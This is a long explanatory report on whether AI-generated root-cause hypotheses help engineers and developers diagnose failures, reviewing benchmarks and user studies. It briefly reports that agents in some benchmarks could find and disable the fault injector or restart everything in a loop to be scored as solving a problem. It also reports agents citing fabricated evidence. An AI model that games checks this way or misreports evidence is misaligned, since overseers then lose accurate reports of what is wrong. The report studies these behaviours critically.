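# Do AI-generated explanations help people find the root cause of failures?

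## What is a generated root-cause hypothesis, and what would it mean for it to help?

Root-cause analysis means finding out why something failed in order to repair it and prevent the same failure from happening again. In software, an on-call engineer usually does this, responding to alerts about a running service and examining its telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces it records). Developers do much the same when a program misbehaves, and clinicians do it with symptoms and test results. When an AI agent fails a task, the people who build it read its execution trace, the step-by-step record of its actions, tool calls and errors. This report uses "analyst" for anyone who has to decide what caused a failure.

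A language model can read the same records and write an account of what went wrong, called a generated root-cause hypothesis. The account names a candidate cause, usually explains briefly how it could have led to the failure, and cites some evidence. It is a guess until someone tests it, even if the writing is polished.

### How an investigation works

*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, describes troubleshooting as a loop. The engineer looks at the system, proposes possible causes, works out what each would imply, gathers evidence, rules out the causes that don't fit the evidence, and repeats. The evidence can come from comparing the system's current state with what each hypothesis predicts, or from making a controlled change and observing the result.

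A good test comes out differently under different hypotheses. Suppose an application can't reach its database, either because the network is down or because the database is refusing connections. Logging in with the application's own credentials can rule out the refusal. A ping from the engineer's workstation is a poorer test of the network, since a firewall may block the workstation but let the application through.

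In the chapter's case study, a plausible theory is ruled out this way. An application's response time had risen nearly tenfold, and a developer noticed that a particular kind of database call had risen along with it. That call is often a sign of a missing index, so the team began looking for the index to add. Then they found that images, which never touched the database, had slowed down too. The correlation was spurious, and the actual cause was an old bug in the application's access control. A security scanner had triggered the bug, creating thousands of needless records that the application then checked on every request.

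People often guess the wrong cause of a failure even without AI. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) asked 20 participants from a graduate software engineering course, many of them working developers, to fix three small broken programs and write down their hypotheses as they worked. The median was two hypotheses per defect, and 39% of all hypotheses were correct. Participants who had a correct hypothesis by the time they had read the code were about five times as likely to fix the defect.

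The experiment also gave some participants two ready-made hypotheses, one right and one wrong, with the wrong one always first. Those participants were six times more likely to succeed, while pointing people to suspicious lines of code made no significant difference. This is encouraging for generated hypotheses, but the researchers took theirs from answers on a programming forum, so one was always correct, and each came with steps for testing it. Hypotheses from a language model may not include a correct one or come with steps for testing them.

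### Symptoms, triggers and causes

An invented incident helps distinguish the terms. An online shop runs its checkout service on two machines and deploys a new version to both at 14:00. By 14:10, many checkout pages take three seconds to load instead of a third of a second. A language model processes the records and generates an explanation and a recommendation: the new version added a call to a tax calculator, which is delaying customers' requests, so the team should go back to the old version. The actual cause is a reporting job that started on one of the two machines at 14:08 and is using up its processor.

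The symptom is the problem people notice, in this case the slow pages. The trigger is the event that set off the failure, here the start of the reporting job. The root cause is the fault or condition whose removal would have prevented the failure. Here, the job used up a processor that checkout needs. Contributing factors are other conditions that helped cause the failure, such as the lack of a limit on how much processor time a job may take.

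Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause depends partly on who is looking at it. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* gives the example of slow database reads, which are a symptom to the database engineer but a cause to the engineer looking at a slow website. According to the same chapter, an incident can have several root causes, each of which should be fixed.

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of the company's incident reviews from 2010 to 2017, also separates triggers from root causes. New software versions made up 37% of the triggers and configuration changes 31%. Software faults made up about 41% of the root causes and failures of the development process about 20%. Since most of the triggers were new versions or configuration changes, it is sensible to suspect a recent deployment, and an engineer without AI would probably have started there too.

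A more basic objection is that complex failures have no root cause at all. Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that large systems have so many layers of defence that it takes several faults together to bring one down. Each fault is necessary but only the combination is sufficient, so singling one out reflects a desire for something to blame more than it describes the failure. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies the argument to web outages. Surfing Complexity's *The problem with a root cause is that it explains too much* (2024), a post on Lorin Hochstein's blog about incidents, adds that the weaknesses people call root causes are present all the time, yet the system mostly stays up. A later post, Surfing Complexity's *Labeling a root cause is predicting the future, poorly* (2025), argues that the label is a prediction of which weakness will matter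 next, and that nobody can predict this.

Much of this seems right, but the analyst still has to intervene somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat a cause as something one could change in order to change the effect. If every contributor was necessary, as Cook assumes, then removing any one of them would have prevented this particular failure, and the analyst can choose among them by what each repair would cost and what else it would prevent. One reader of the 2025 post similarly suggested that teams weigh probability and impact. The Cynefin Company's *Root 'cause' & complexity* (2021) sharply criticizes both people who would abandon root-cause analysis and people who think it is enough.

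A generated hypothesis can therefore be true but incomplete, and a reasonable answer may be counted wrong if the answer key lists only one cause. Some answers are still better than others. In the invented incident, the team could fix the problem by moving the job, capping it or giving checkout its own machine, but not by undoing the deployment.

### How a language model arrives at a hypothesis

In the simpler arrangement, a program gathers evidence when the alert fires, which might include the alert, log lines from around that time, some metrics, a list of recent deployments and write-ups of similar past incidents. The program trims this evidence to fit the model's input limit and adds an instruction to name the likely cause. The model then writes its report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, given all the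 text so far. It can use only that text and what it learned in training. If the evidence includes checkout's logs and the deployment list but no record of what else was running on the machine, the model could at best guess that the reporting job was responsible.

An agent can, in principle, get around this limit. It starts with the alert and a set of tools for querying telemetry. The model writes a query, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and this repeats until the model writes a final report or the budget runs out. The agent could therefore look up the processor graph. But each query depends on the text so far, including the model's own early guesses. An agent that starts with the deployment may fetch the code change, then the traces of the tax call, and write a well-documented report without ever checking the machine.

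Boris Tane has founded a company on the idea that agents should investigate every incident and page a human only when they are stuck, "with the evidence already assembled". Hochstein (2026) discusses this proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* and worries that an agent will attempt a repair, make matters worse and leave people to untangle the original problem from the one it caused. Even if the agent attempts no repair, it still selects which evidence the human sees first.

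Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as reasoning. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that it does not. They focus on abduction, which means inferring a possible cause from an effect, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. They say models have learned the form of such explanations from human writing and produce candidates without checking them against reality, unless other systems are attached. An agent with access to telemetry has such systems, so their argument applies most strongly to a model given only the prepared bundle. Others think models have an implicit picture of the world and can reason within it to some degree. The analyst doesn't need to settle this, because a human expert's hypothesis would need testing too.

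### Why a coherent story can be false

Abduction can suggest a cause but can't establish it, however well the explanation is written. If a slow deployment would make checkout slow, and checkout is slow, then perhaps the deployment was the cause, but many other things would also make checkout slow. A story is coherent when its parts fit each other and the facts it mentions. A false story can easily be coherent, particularly if it leaves out the facts that don't fit. In the philosophers' stock example, a barometer's needle drops before a storm, but forcing the needle down by hand won't cause a storm, because air pressure drives both.

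The generated report might even cite accurate evidence. Suppose it says that the tax call takes 400 milliseconds, far longer than it did in testing. That is true, and it is just what one would expect if the processor were overloaded, since everything on that machine is slow. Bayes' theorem shows how little such a fact is worth. For a piece of evidence e, and with only two candidates, the deployment (D) and the other job (J):

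P(D | e) / P(J | e) = [P(e | D) / P(e | J)] × [P(D) / P(J)]

The last term is the odds before the evidence came in, and the term in square brackets before it is how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Say the timing and past experience put the odds at two to one for the deployment. The slow tax call is about equally likely either way, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay at two to one, however many facts of this sort the report piles up. Now suppose the team goes back to the old version and checkout stays slow. If that has a 5% chance under the deployment hypothesis and a 90% chance under the other, the odds fall to one to nine, and the deployment is down to a 10% probability. (The numbers are as invented as the incident.)

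Several observations would separate the two:

| Evidence | If the deployment is the cause | If the other job is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Response time on each machine | Slow on both | Slow only where the job runs |
| Start of the slowdown | When the new version takes traffic, about 14:00 | When the job starts, 14:08 |
| Processor use | No other process crowds checkout out | The job takes nearly all of it and checkout waits |
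| Request traces | Extra time sits in the tax call | Extra time is spread over every step |
| Other services on the machine | Normal | Also slow |
| Old version restored, job still running | Checkout recovers | Checkout stays slow |
| Job paused, new version left in place | Checkout stays slow | Checkout recovers |

The first five require only existing telemetry. The last two require changing the system, and their results can be misleading. For example, if the reporting job happens to finish while the engineers are restoring the old version, checkout will recover and the wrong explanation will appear to be confirmed.

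### How a wrong hypothesis can mislead

Psychologists have named several mistakes the engineer could make when she reads that report. Anchoring means sticking too closely to the first hypothesis you encounter, so that later evidence changes your view too little. She might see that only one machine is slow and conclude that the deployment must have gone badly on that machine. Confirmation bias means seeking out evidence for what you already believe, or giving it extra weight. She might study the traces of the tax call and never open the processor graph. Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion instead of checking for yourself, as she would if she restored the old version without looking at anything. The three biases overlap, and only automation bias requires a machine. For example, a colleague's first remark can also anchor people.

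Biases are hard to observe directly, so experiments often count what people do with the suggestions they get:

Over-reliance = wrong suggestions that people follow ÷ all wrong suggestions they receive

Under-reliance = correct suggestions that people do not follow ÷ all correct suggestions they receive

In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, the model is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. Analysts accept 63 of the correct hypotheses and 18 of the wrong ones, so their under-reliance is 7/70, or 10%, and their over-reliance is 18/30, or 60%. Rejecting a wrong hypothesis doesn't by itself reveal the true cause. If the analysts find the true cause in 8 of the 12 cases where they rejected a wrong hypothesis, and in none of the 7 where they rejected a correct one, they are right 71 times in total. Accepting every hypothesis would have made them right 70 times, so their checking produced a net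 gain of only one correct diagnosis.

The two rates should be reported together, because an analyst who rejects every hypothesis has an over-reliance rate of zero but gets no benefit from the tool.

### What would count as help

Most obviously, a generated hypothesis helps if analysts find the correct cause, or enough of several causes to act on, more often with it than without it. Comparing the model with a perfect investigator would be unfair, because people's own first guesses are often wrong.

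Time matters too, especially during an outage, but it is hard to interpret. Time to resolution runs from the detection of an incident to its repair, and teams can often restore a service without knowing what broke it. Google tells its engineers to restore service before they look for causes. In the case study above, the team moved the struggling application to more powerful hardware so that the customer's launch could go ahead, and the cause was found later. A tool could shorten outages this way without helping anyone learn what caused them. A short time to diagnosis is also misleading if the diagnosis is wrong.

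That is one reason to look at the quality of the fix, meaning whether it removes the cause and whether the failure comes back. The shop that restores its old checkout version may be slow again the next time the reporting job runs. Another outcome is how often analysts reject wrong causes, which falls as over-reliance rises. Analysts' confidence should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the diagnoses they are 80% sure about turn out to be correct. An engineer with a wrong diagnosis will keep checking the processor graph only if they are unsure of it.

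The list excludes satisfaction ratings, which are easy to collect, because analysts usually give them before anyone has established the true cause. A fluent wrong answer can therefore please them as much as a right one. A tool that made analysts run two more tests might help them more even if they liked it less. Ratings are still useful for predicting whether engineers will keep using a tool.

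## How often are the generated hypotheses right, and how do they fail?

In a realistic 2026 test of models working on their own, the better agents named the right cause in between half and three quarters of cases. They did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure.

### Accuracy on injected faults

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on failures deliberately introduced into small cloud applications, such as a hotel-booking site and a social network. An agent can query metrics, logs and traces and run commands on the system. It submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the failure. Each agent attempted each of the 90 problems three times.

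A second language model marks the diagnosis against a description of the fault, using nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began, three about whether it identifies the mechanism, such as a wrong port number, and three about whether it names too many components or too few. A diagnosis needs at least seven yeses to pass. A human expert independently marked 100 of the diagnoses and agreed with the model's verdict on 95. The standard seems reasonable, though a diagnosis can pass with a couple of mistakes.

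| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses, no noise | With noise | Unfamiliar failures only, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 38.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 25.6% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 15.4% |

Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, while Stratus is a research agent built for this kind of work. "Noise" means brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a process that crashes and restarts by itself. Real systems usually have such disturbances, so the noisy column is probably closer to what an analyst would see. Even the best agent was wrong 37% of the time in that column. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones released since then may well do better.

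The last column covers 13 problems with faults that earlier benchmarks lacked, such as failing disks, or an overload that continues after its original cause is gone. Each figure in that column comes from only 39 runs, so Claude Code's better result with noise (20 correct) than without it (15) is probably luck. But all four agents did far worse on these problems than on the others, and that is unlikely to be luck.

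The easier problems include 34 that Clark and colleagues took from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. They say these pose little challenge to agents with strong models, and cite Stratus, which repaired over 80% of them. But even without noise, the three better agents diagnosed only 71% to 77% of these problems correctly, so roughly a quarter of their hypotheses about these simple faults were wrong.

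Agents still repaired the failure in 22% to 62% of the runs they had misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes the agent saw that the failure persisted and tried a new hypothesis. Other times it applied a standard remedy for a familiar symptom, which happened to work. This is another way a recovery can seem to confirm a wrong report.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a study on recorded failures, reported far lower scores. It tested six models that companies can run on their own hardware, using 152 injected faults from a collection called GAIA and 148 from OpenRCA, a benchmark built on recorded telemetry. To isolate the models' reasoning, the researchers first used ordinary programs to turn the telemetry into a list of alerts, and drew up a map of which components depend on which. The model either answered in one pass or explored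 the map with simple tools. It then had to give three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component and a type of fault from a fixed list. The researchers did 48,000 such runs, withholding one kind of telemetry in some of them to see whether it mattered.

A hypothesis counted as correct only if both the component and the type of fault matched. The best model's top hypothesis was correct in 31% of runs on GAIA and 3.5% on OpenRCA. Random guessing would be correct 2% of the time on GAIA and 0.1% on OpenRCA. OpenRCA is harder partly because it has 60 components and 15 types of fault, compared with 24 and 5 on GAIA.

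Letting models investigate step by step didn't reliably help. The smallest models got much worse when they had to write a plan and carry it out, and one of them failed to finish 87% of those runs.

All six models were from 2024 or early 2025, and most were small, so 3.5% is not a good estimate of what a commercial product would score today. The study's record of how the models went wrong is more useful.

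### How injected faults differ from real incidents

In all of these benchmarks, the right answer is certain because someone caused the failure deliberately. In a real incident, the answer comes from an engineer's later review, which may be incomplete or wrong.

Many benchmarks cause their failures with chaos-engineering tools, which kill processes or slow down networks to test whether a system copes. Clark and colleagues object that these tools produce symptoms without any underlying defect, so the only real fix is to switch off the tool. By their count, 6 of ITBench's 36 scenarios work this way. They add that an agent in ITBench or AIOpsLab can find the program that injects the fault and disable it, and that restarting everything in a loop counts as solving 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems. They are promoting a rival benchmark, SREGym, which plants actual defects and hides the injector from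 the agent, but their complaints are specific enough for anyone to check.

Even so, its applications are demonstration software with good telemetry. A company's own systems are usually larger and worse documented, and the crucial log may not exist, which would make real incidents harder to diagnose. But real failures are also more repetitive than benchmark faults, which designers choose for variety. For example, most of the triggers in Google's incident reviews were recent changes, so an agent that always checked those first would often be looking in the right place. Accuracy on a particular company's incidents could therefore be higher or lower than the benchmark figures, and the company would have to measure it.

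### Stopping at the first anomaly

Clark and colleagues read the agents' records and found that all the agents tended to treat something that looked wrong as the cause and stop looking. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus named a different component that had a low memory limit as the cause, and Claude Code named the tracing system. Neither agent inspected the front end in any run.

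In a worse case, a database's password had been changed so that a service could no longer log in. The agents often blamed the crash on a lack of memory, even though they had seen that the service could reach the database over the network and failed only when it tried to use it, as it would with a bad password. In one run, the agent listed the password command several times as a possible cause but still submitted the memory explanation.

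Riddell and colleagues call this anchoring too. They identified 16 reasoning failures from samples of the models' output, then used GPT-5 to label these failures in 3,073 of the runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the annotations, and agreement was high. Anchoring was more common in some model families than in others, and it was among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Runs that showed it were correct less often, by at least 15 percentage points and at least 45% in relative terms. The same was true of runs that showed failure to drop a claim after contrary evidence appeared, arbitrary choice of evidence, or repeating the same steps without progress.

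These are correlations, and a hard problem could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer. If so, preventing the anchoring would help less than we would expect from the numbers.

Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer, by contrast, would keep considering several hypotheses until finding the real cause. But they didn't test any engineers, and the developers in Alaboudi and LaToza's study typically came up with only a couple of hypotheses, so the comparison probably overstates how well people do.

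### Mistaking the symptom for the source

Faults spread from one component to another, so the most prominent alarm may come from a component that is working properly. Riddell and colleagues list one resulting mistake as blaming the component that reports a symptom instead of the one that causes it. All the models they tested made this mistake at similar rates, and the researchers suspect that the models lack knowledge specific to this kind of diagnosis.

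The failing disk in SREGym, for example, returned occasional read errors, and the databases stored on it crashed with input/output errors. Three agents each had three runs without noise, and none identified the fault in any run. They blamed dropped connections, too many user requests, or poor error handling in the application. None suggested that the hardware might be defective or ran the usual disk checks, although an input/output error is an obvious reason to do so.

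The same problem arises when the failed system is an AI agent or a team of them. For example, one agent might misread a document, the next builds on the misreading, and an error appears several steps later. Wang (2026), in *AGENTTRACE*, generated 550 artificial execution traces of such teams, each 8 to 15 steps long, with a bug planted at a known step. A language model that read the whole trace correctly identified that step 68.5% of the time.

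Of the model's 173 wrong answers, 82 (47.4%) picked the step where the error appeared. Another 45 were one step away from the bug, 31 picked some other step between the bug and the error, and 15 were completely off. In one of Wang's examples, a coding agent writes a faulty comparison at step 3, a reviewing agent approves it at step 4, and the tests crash at step 5. The model picked step 5 instead of step 3. The prompt had already included where the system failed and asked for the earliest step that led there, so nearly half of the wrong answers repeated information from the prompt.

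The 68.5% came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is too old for the figure to be carried over to current models. I would be equally careful with the 94.9% scored by Wang's own method, which uses no language model. It ranks steps mostly by their position in the trace, and Wang had planted 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3. Ranking by position alone scored 87.3%. Wang argues that early mistakes also matter most in deployed systems, which is plausible, but confirming it would require traces from real failures.

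### Missing and invented evidence

*LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a University of Waterloo summary by the same research group, names the two most frequent of the 16 reasoning failures. One is fabricated evidence, where the model cites an alert, metric, log or trace that was not in its input. The other is insufficient evidence, where the model cites real evidence that is too weak or general to support its claim. Runs contained about five different reasoning failures on average.

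Part of this may come from the task, because the models had to give three hypotheses even if they had only one good idea, and the researchers noticed them struggling to come up with a second and third. One bad hypothesis was enough for the whole run to be marked. This also explains the odd result that runs marked for insufficient evidence were somewhat more likely to contain a correct answer, since the weak evidence often belonged to a different hypothesis. So an analyst who finds a badly supported claim in a report should discount that claim, but can't infer much about the others.

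An invented cause can fit the real evidence very well. In one SREGym problem, a bad setting made programs spend much of their time clearing out unused memory. The agent noticed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front end sending a request and a service answering it, although the service took only microseconds. It concluded that the delay must be in the network and reported a nonexistent rule that added about 150 milliseconds in each direction, which would have explained the gap. The agent never looked at the memory setting, and it proposed repairs to the network.

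An engineer could have exposed this story by listing the network rules on that machine. A similar check exposes fabricated evidence, because the cited log line won't be there. Insufficient evidence is harder to catch because every citation is accurate, as with the slow tax call in the invented checkout incident.

### Correct answers that go unused

Some companies already have a conventional diagnostic program and want a language model to combine its output with everything else they know. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested whether this improves the diagnosis. The main test used 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, each either normal or with one of five faults. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed each run twice, first from a numerical summary alone and then with an extra line giving a diagnostic program's answer. The program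 was a fairly simple statistical classifier trained on data from the plant.

On average, the language models were right 64.67% of the time alone and 77.43% of the time when given the specialist's answer. The specialist alone was right 83.33% of the time, so the plant's owner would have done better to ignore the language models. Using them lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, although the size of the loss is uncertain (95% interval from 0.7 to 12.0).

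This was a waste, because each source was right in some cases where the other was wrong. Across 1,050 cases (seven models with 150 runs each), the specialist was right in 875, and only the language model was right in another 99. Always picking the right source would therefore have given 974 correct answers (92.76%), compared with 813 for the actual combination.

Most of the loss came from models not adopting good corrections. Only the specialist was right in 295 cases, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. The opposite mistake, giving up a correct diagnosis because the specialist disagreed, happened in 15 of 99 cases. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never adopted a correction, good or bad, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 56 of 58 good corrections but kept its own correct answer in only 3 of 12 cases.

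Kim tried several fixes. When told to weigh both sources and not defer automatically, the models kept more of their own answers, both right and wrong, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. Adding the model's own earlier diagnosis to the prompt lowered accuracy to 72.2%, and the models missed 215 of the 295 corrections. They seem to have anchored on their first answers, though Kim notes that the order of the lines in the prompt could also explain the result. Asking four of the models for more reasoning effort improved their unaided diagnoses by 5.2 points but the combined ones by only 2.2, which may be chance.

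The exact numbers warrant caution. The prompt described the specialist's answer as a prior, not as physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it. Kim also chose a specialist that disagreed with the models often enough to be worth studying, and the models returned only labels, without the causal explanation that an analyst would read. Still, tests on data from machine bearings gave broadly similar results. In 22 comparisons, the combination clearly beat the better source once and clearly lost three times.

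### Is the limit reasoning or evidence?

When an agent names the wrong cause, it may have reasoned badly or lacked the evidence it needed. Two firms that sell monitoring software have published tests that support opposite explanations, and each result supports the case for that firm's product.

*Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?* (Palacin and Brown, 2025) describes a test by ClickHouse, which sells a database and monitoring tools built on it. ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineer, the person who gets the alert.) The test used a demonstration shop with one of four faults switched on. The testers let the models query the shop's telemetry freely and simply asked what was wrong. When a model went wrong, the testers, who had already worked out the cause, asked it further questions or gave it a hint.

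In the first case, payments failed for customers with gold loyalty status. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 found this at once, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it only after a hint that the problem was with payments. In the second case, a faulty cache was overloading the service that recommends products. Claude found the right service and correctly identified that it kept restarting because it had hit its processor limit, but it found the cache only after the testers asked why the processor was so busy. An engineer who didn't know the answer could easily have asked that. Palacin and Brown say that models tend to lock onto one line of reasoning, and they conclude that models can't yet do the job alone. GPT-5, new at the time, was no better. The two recommend that engineers stay in charge and use a fast, searchable store of telemetry, a product that ClickHouse sells.

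InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering* describes a test of eleven models by Nikolay Sivko, an engineer at Coroot. Coroot's software sorts through the telemetry first and gives the model one compact summary, and the model does no further searching. Sivko slowed the connection between a catalogue service and its database, then gave the models the resulting summary, which included misleading signals. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all found the cause, as did most of the larger freely available models. Sivko judged that the reasoning part "is basically solved" and that the remaining work is in preparing the evidence, which is what Coroot's product does.

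This is a lot to conclude from one fault. Sivko had also created it with a chaos-engineering tool, and the models passed by naming the experiment and saying that someone should delete it. The summary must therefore have contained some sign of the experiment, and production failures don't include such a clue. However, the models were much newer than ClickHouse's and had better evidence, so their better results don't really contradict ClickHouse's.

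Other results support Sivko's emphasis on choosing the evidence well. When Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts from request traces, their models' hypotheses often became more accurate, apparently because those alerts were numerous and distracted from rarer signals. Withholding metrics or logs made the hypotheses less accurate. Kim found that most models were less easily misled by wrong advice about bearings when the data came with the frequencies each type of damage produces.

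But models still make reasoning errors. The agents that blamed memory for the password failure had the decisive observation available. Kim's models were at least about as recent as Sivko's, yet in 140 cases they failed to use the correct answer when it was written in the prompt. InfoQ notes that agents can fetch a signal that a prepared summary lacks. This is true in principle, but the agents facing the failing disk were free to check the disk and never did.

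Palacin and Brown recommend language models for summarizing findings and drafting updates, and the writing in their examples is competent even when the diagnosis is wrong. Gemini's first report attributed the payment failure to a connection that stayed open for over three minutes. The duration was accurate, but the connection was supposed to stay open. The report had headings for the issue, the root cause and the solution, and it recommended three unnecessary fixes.

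## Do people find causes faster or more often with generated hypotheses?

People fix more bugs when they are given a correct hypothesis. Help from a language model is sometimes wrong, and results in experiments with it have ranged from large gains to a loss. Most of these experiments found little or no time savings. The controlled experiments so far are small or use very short programs, and none involves on-call engineers diagnosing a cloud incident.

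### When one of the hypotheses is right

Alaboudi and LaToza gave each of 20 participants three web programs of about 40 lines to debug: one without help, one with two suspicious code locations and one with two hypotheses. They rotated the help among the programs so that an easy program would not favour one kind. Participants fixed 11 of 20 programs without help, 13 of 20 with locations and 16 of 20 with hypotheses.

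Participants succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts (80%) with hypotheses and 11 of 20 (55%) without help. The "six times" in the study's headline result is a ratio of odds, meaning successes divided by failures. This ratio is 3.3 in the raw data and 6.2 after adjusting for the program and the participant's experience and knowledge. The effect is large for a few lines of text, but with only 20 attempts per condition, the true effect could be much smaller. Time did not differ significantly.

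The researchers took the wrong hypothesis in each pair from a Stack Overflow question about a bug with similar symptoms but a different cause. In one program, a hidden part of a web page failed to appear. The wrong hypothesis was that the setting that controls visibility caused the problem. The right one was that the code might be misusing a function that returns a list of page elements, not a single element.

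The wrong hypothesis always came with a right one, so someone who tested the wrong one first and ruled it out could move on to the other. The gain from 55% to 80% is therefore closer to what a model could achieve when its list includes the right answer.

Before the experiment, Alaboudi and LaToza watched recordings of three programmers at work. One couldn't get a face-detection program to compile and spent about 20 minutes testing suggestions from Stack Overflow, all of them wrong. Then two people watching his live stream suggested that he hadn't linked an image library correctly, and he soon found the fix.

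The experiment also measured how often participants fixed the program, which understates how often they knew the cause. They failed to fix it in 20 of the 60 attempts, but in six of those they had written down the right hypothesis. One participant had worked out that the page elements were in a list, but then changed an irrelevant part of the code.

### Better explanations of error messages

Two larger experiments tested whether a language model can explain programming errors better than the standard error message. Explaining these errors is easier than root-cause analysis because the standard message usually indicates roughly what is wrong and where.

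Santos and Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, asked 106 first-year students to fix six short C programs that wouldn't compile. Each student saw the compiler's own message for two programs, GPT-4's explanation for two, and an explanation by one of the researchers for two. GPT-4's explanations had no major errors, and each included a corrected copy of the whole program.

Students were significantly faster with GPT-4 than with the compiler's message on only one program, by a median of 29 seconds. They were 15 seconds slower on another, and there was no clear difference on the other four. Students were faster with the researcher's explanations than with either alternative on four of the six programs, saving between 44 and 122 seconds compared with the compiler's message.

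GPT-4 and the researcher had suggested equivalent repairs, so the difference probably came from the presentation. In the example Santos and Becker print, the researcher's version is a few lines long and shows the faulty line next to its replacement. GPT-4's has two paragraphs of explanation followed by the full program. An engineer might have the same trouble finding the useful sentence in a long incident report.

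In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) recruited 103 people online who had Python experience. They randomly assigned each person one of four broken programs and one of three error messages: Python's own, a concise rewrite that pointed toward a repair, or a longer rewrite that also explained how to reason about the error. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote both rewrites. Participants had three attempts to repair the program, and hidden tests checked their repairs.

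The published subgroups add up to 21 of 35 people (60%) succeeding with Python's message, 25 of 35 (71%) with the concise rewrite and 24 of 33 (73%) with the longer one. Neither success nor time differed significantly, but an experiment would need over 200 people per group to detect a gain of this size reliably, so the rewrites may well have helped a little.

In one of the four programs, Python's message pointed to a line that was not at fault, while the rewrites named the correct line and cause. Only 3 of 9 people (33%) fixed this program with Python's message, compared with 11 of 17 (65%) with a rewrite. On the other three programs combined, the figures were 18 of 26 (69%) and 38 of 51 (75%). Moraru and colleagues draw no conclusion from such small groups, but the pattern is plausible because an explanation can add more when the visible symptom is misleading. However, models also tend to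 name the visible symptom as the cause, as Wang's tests on agent traces showed.

Participants clearly preferred the rewrites, especially the concise ones, which they rated as simpler and less demanding. The students in the C experiment also preferred GPT-4's explanations to the compiler's messages, although they were rarely any faster with them. Because people in both experiments gave higher ratings without a clear improvement in results, studies that report ratings are hard to interpret. In *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, seven graduate students and nine developers each worked with two crash reports by developers and two that a language model had enhanced. They rated the developers' reports 3.16 out of 5 for explaining the root cause and the enhanced ones 4.66. The enhanced reports may have led them to more causes, but the ratings don't show whether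 they did.

### A group that did worse with a model

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest negative result. The study randomly assigned 29 volunteers to two groups, but four people in the AI group never took part. That left 10 programmers who could consult GPT-4o mini and 15 who couldn't use any AI. Nobody could use a search engine. Each person had two hours to repair nine small programs.

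The programs were in Eiffel, which lets programmers state what each piece of code must achieve. A program prover then checks mathematically whether the code meets that specification. Passing the prover is much stronger evidence that a repair is correct than passing a few tests, since a bad repair can produce the right output for the tested inputs and fail on others.

The AI group had a lower minimum, median and maximum number of solved tasks, and it submitted more incorrect repairs. The published charts don't give exact counts. Participants were told to submit every solution whether or not it worked, and they already knew from the prover which ones failed, so many of the incorrect repairs could be attempts they knew were unfinished.

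The researchers watched about 50 hours of screen recordings. Their main worry is what they call a hallucination loop, in which the model suggests a plausible but wrong repair, the programmer tries it, the prover rejects it, and the programmer keeps adjusting it or asking for another version. This usually happened on the two hardest tasks. People with AI seemed to solve some of the easier tasks faster, but none of them solved the hardest one.

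On the hardest task, one participant received a list of possible problems that included the right repair and several irrelevant ones. The participant tried the suggestions one at a time and gave up before reaching the right one. Huang and colleagues complain that the model's output didn't show which suggestions were more likely to work. The list resembles the pairs of hypotheses in the Stack Overflow experiment, but it was longer and had no instructions for testing each item quickly.

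Blind copying doesn't seem to explain the incorrect submissions. Half of the AI users never pasted any of the model's code, and pasted code ended up in a final version only once. A wrong suggestion can waste an investigator's time even if they eventually reject it, as happened here even though the prover caught every wrong repair. An engineer explaining an outage often has no comparable check.

Results differed with experience, but splitting 25 people into subgroups leaves very few in each, so the differences could easily be chance. Novice programmers did better with the model than without it, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Experienced AI users sent about 5 prompts on average, compared with 25 for the others.

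The main result has the same problem, because the researchers didn't balance the groups by skill. A few strong programmers in the group without AI could have produced the whole difference. Huang and colleagues avoid statistical tests for this reason. GPT-4o mini was also a small model. Current models would probably give better advice on these tasks, but the loops could still occur on problems they can't solve.

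### Explanations for a proposed repair

Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, tested whether explanations help engineers decide if a proposed repair is correct. Their tool, AutoSD, follows much the same loop as a human investigator. A language model writes a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment. A debugger, which can pause a program and show its internal values, runs the experiment. The model then marks the hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided, and after at most three rounds it writes a patch (a change to the code).

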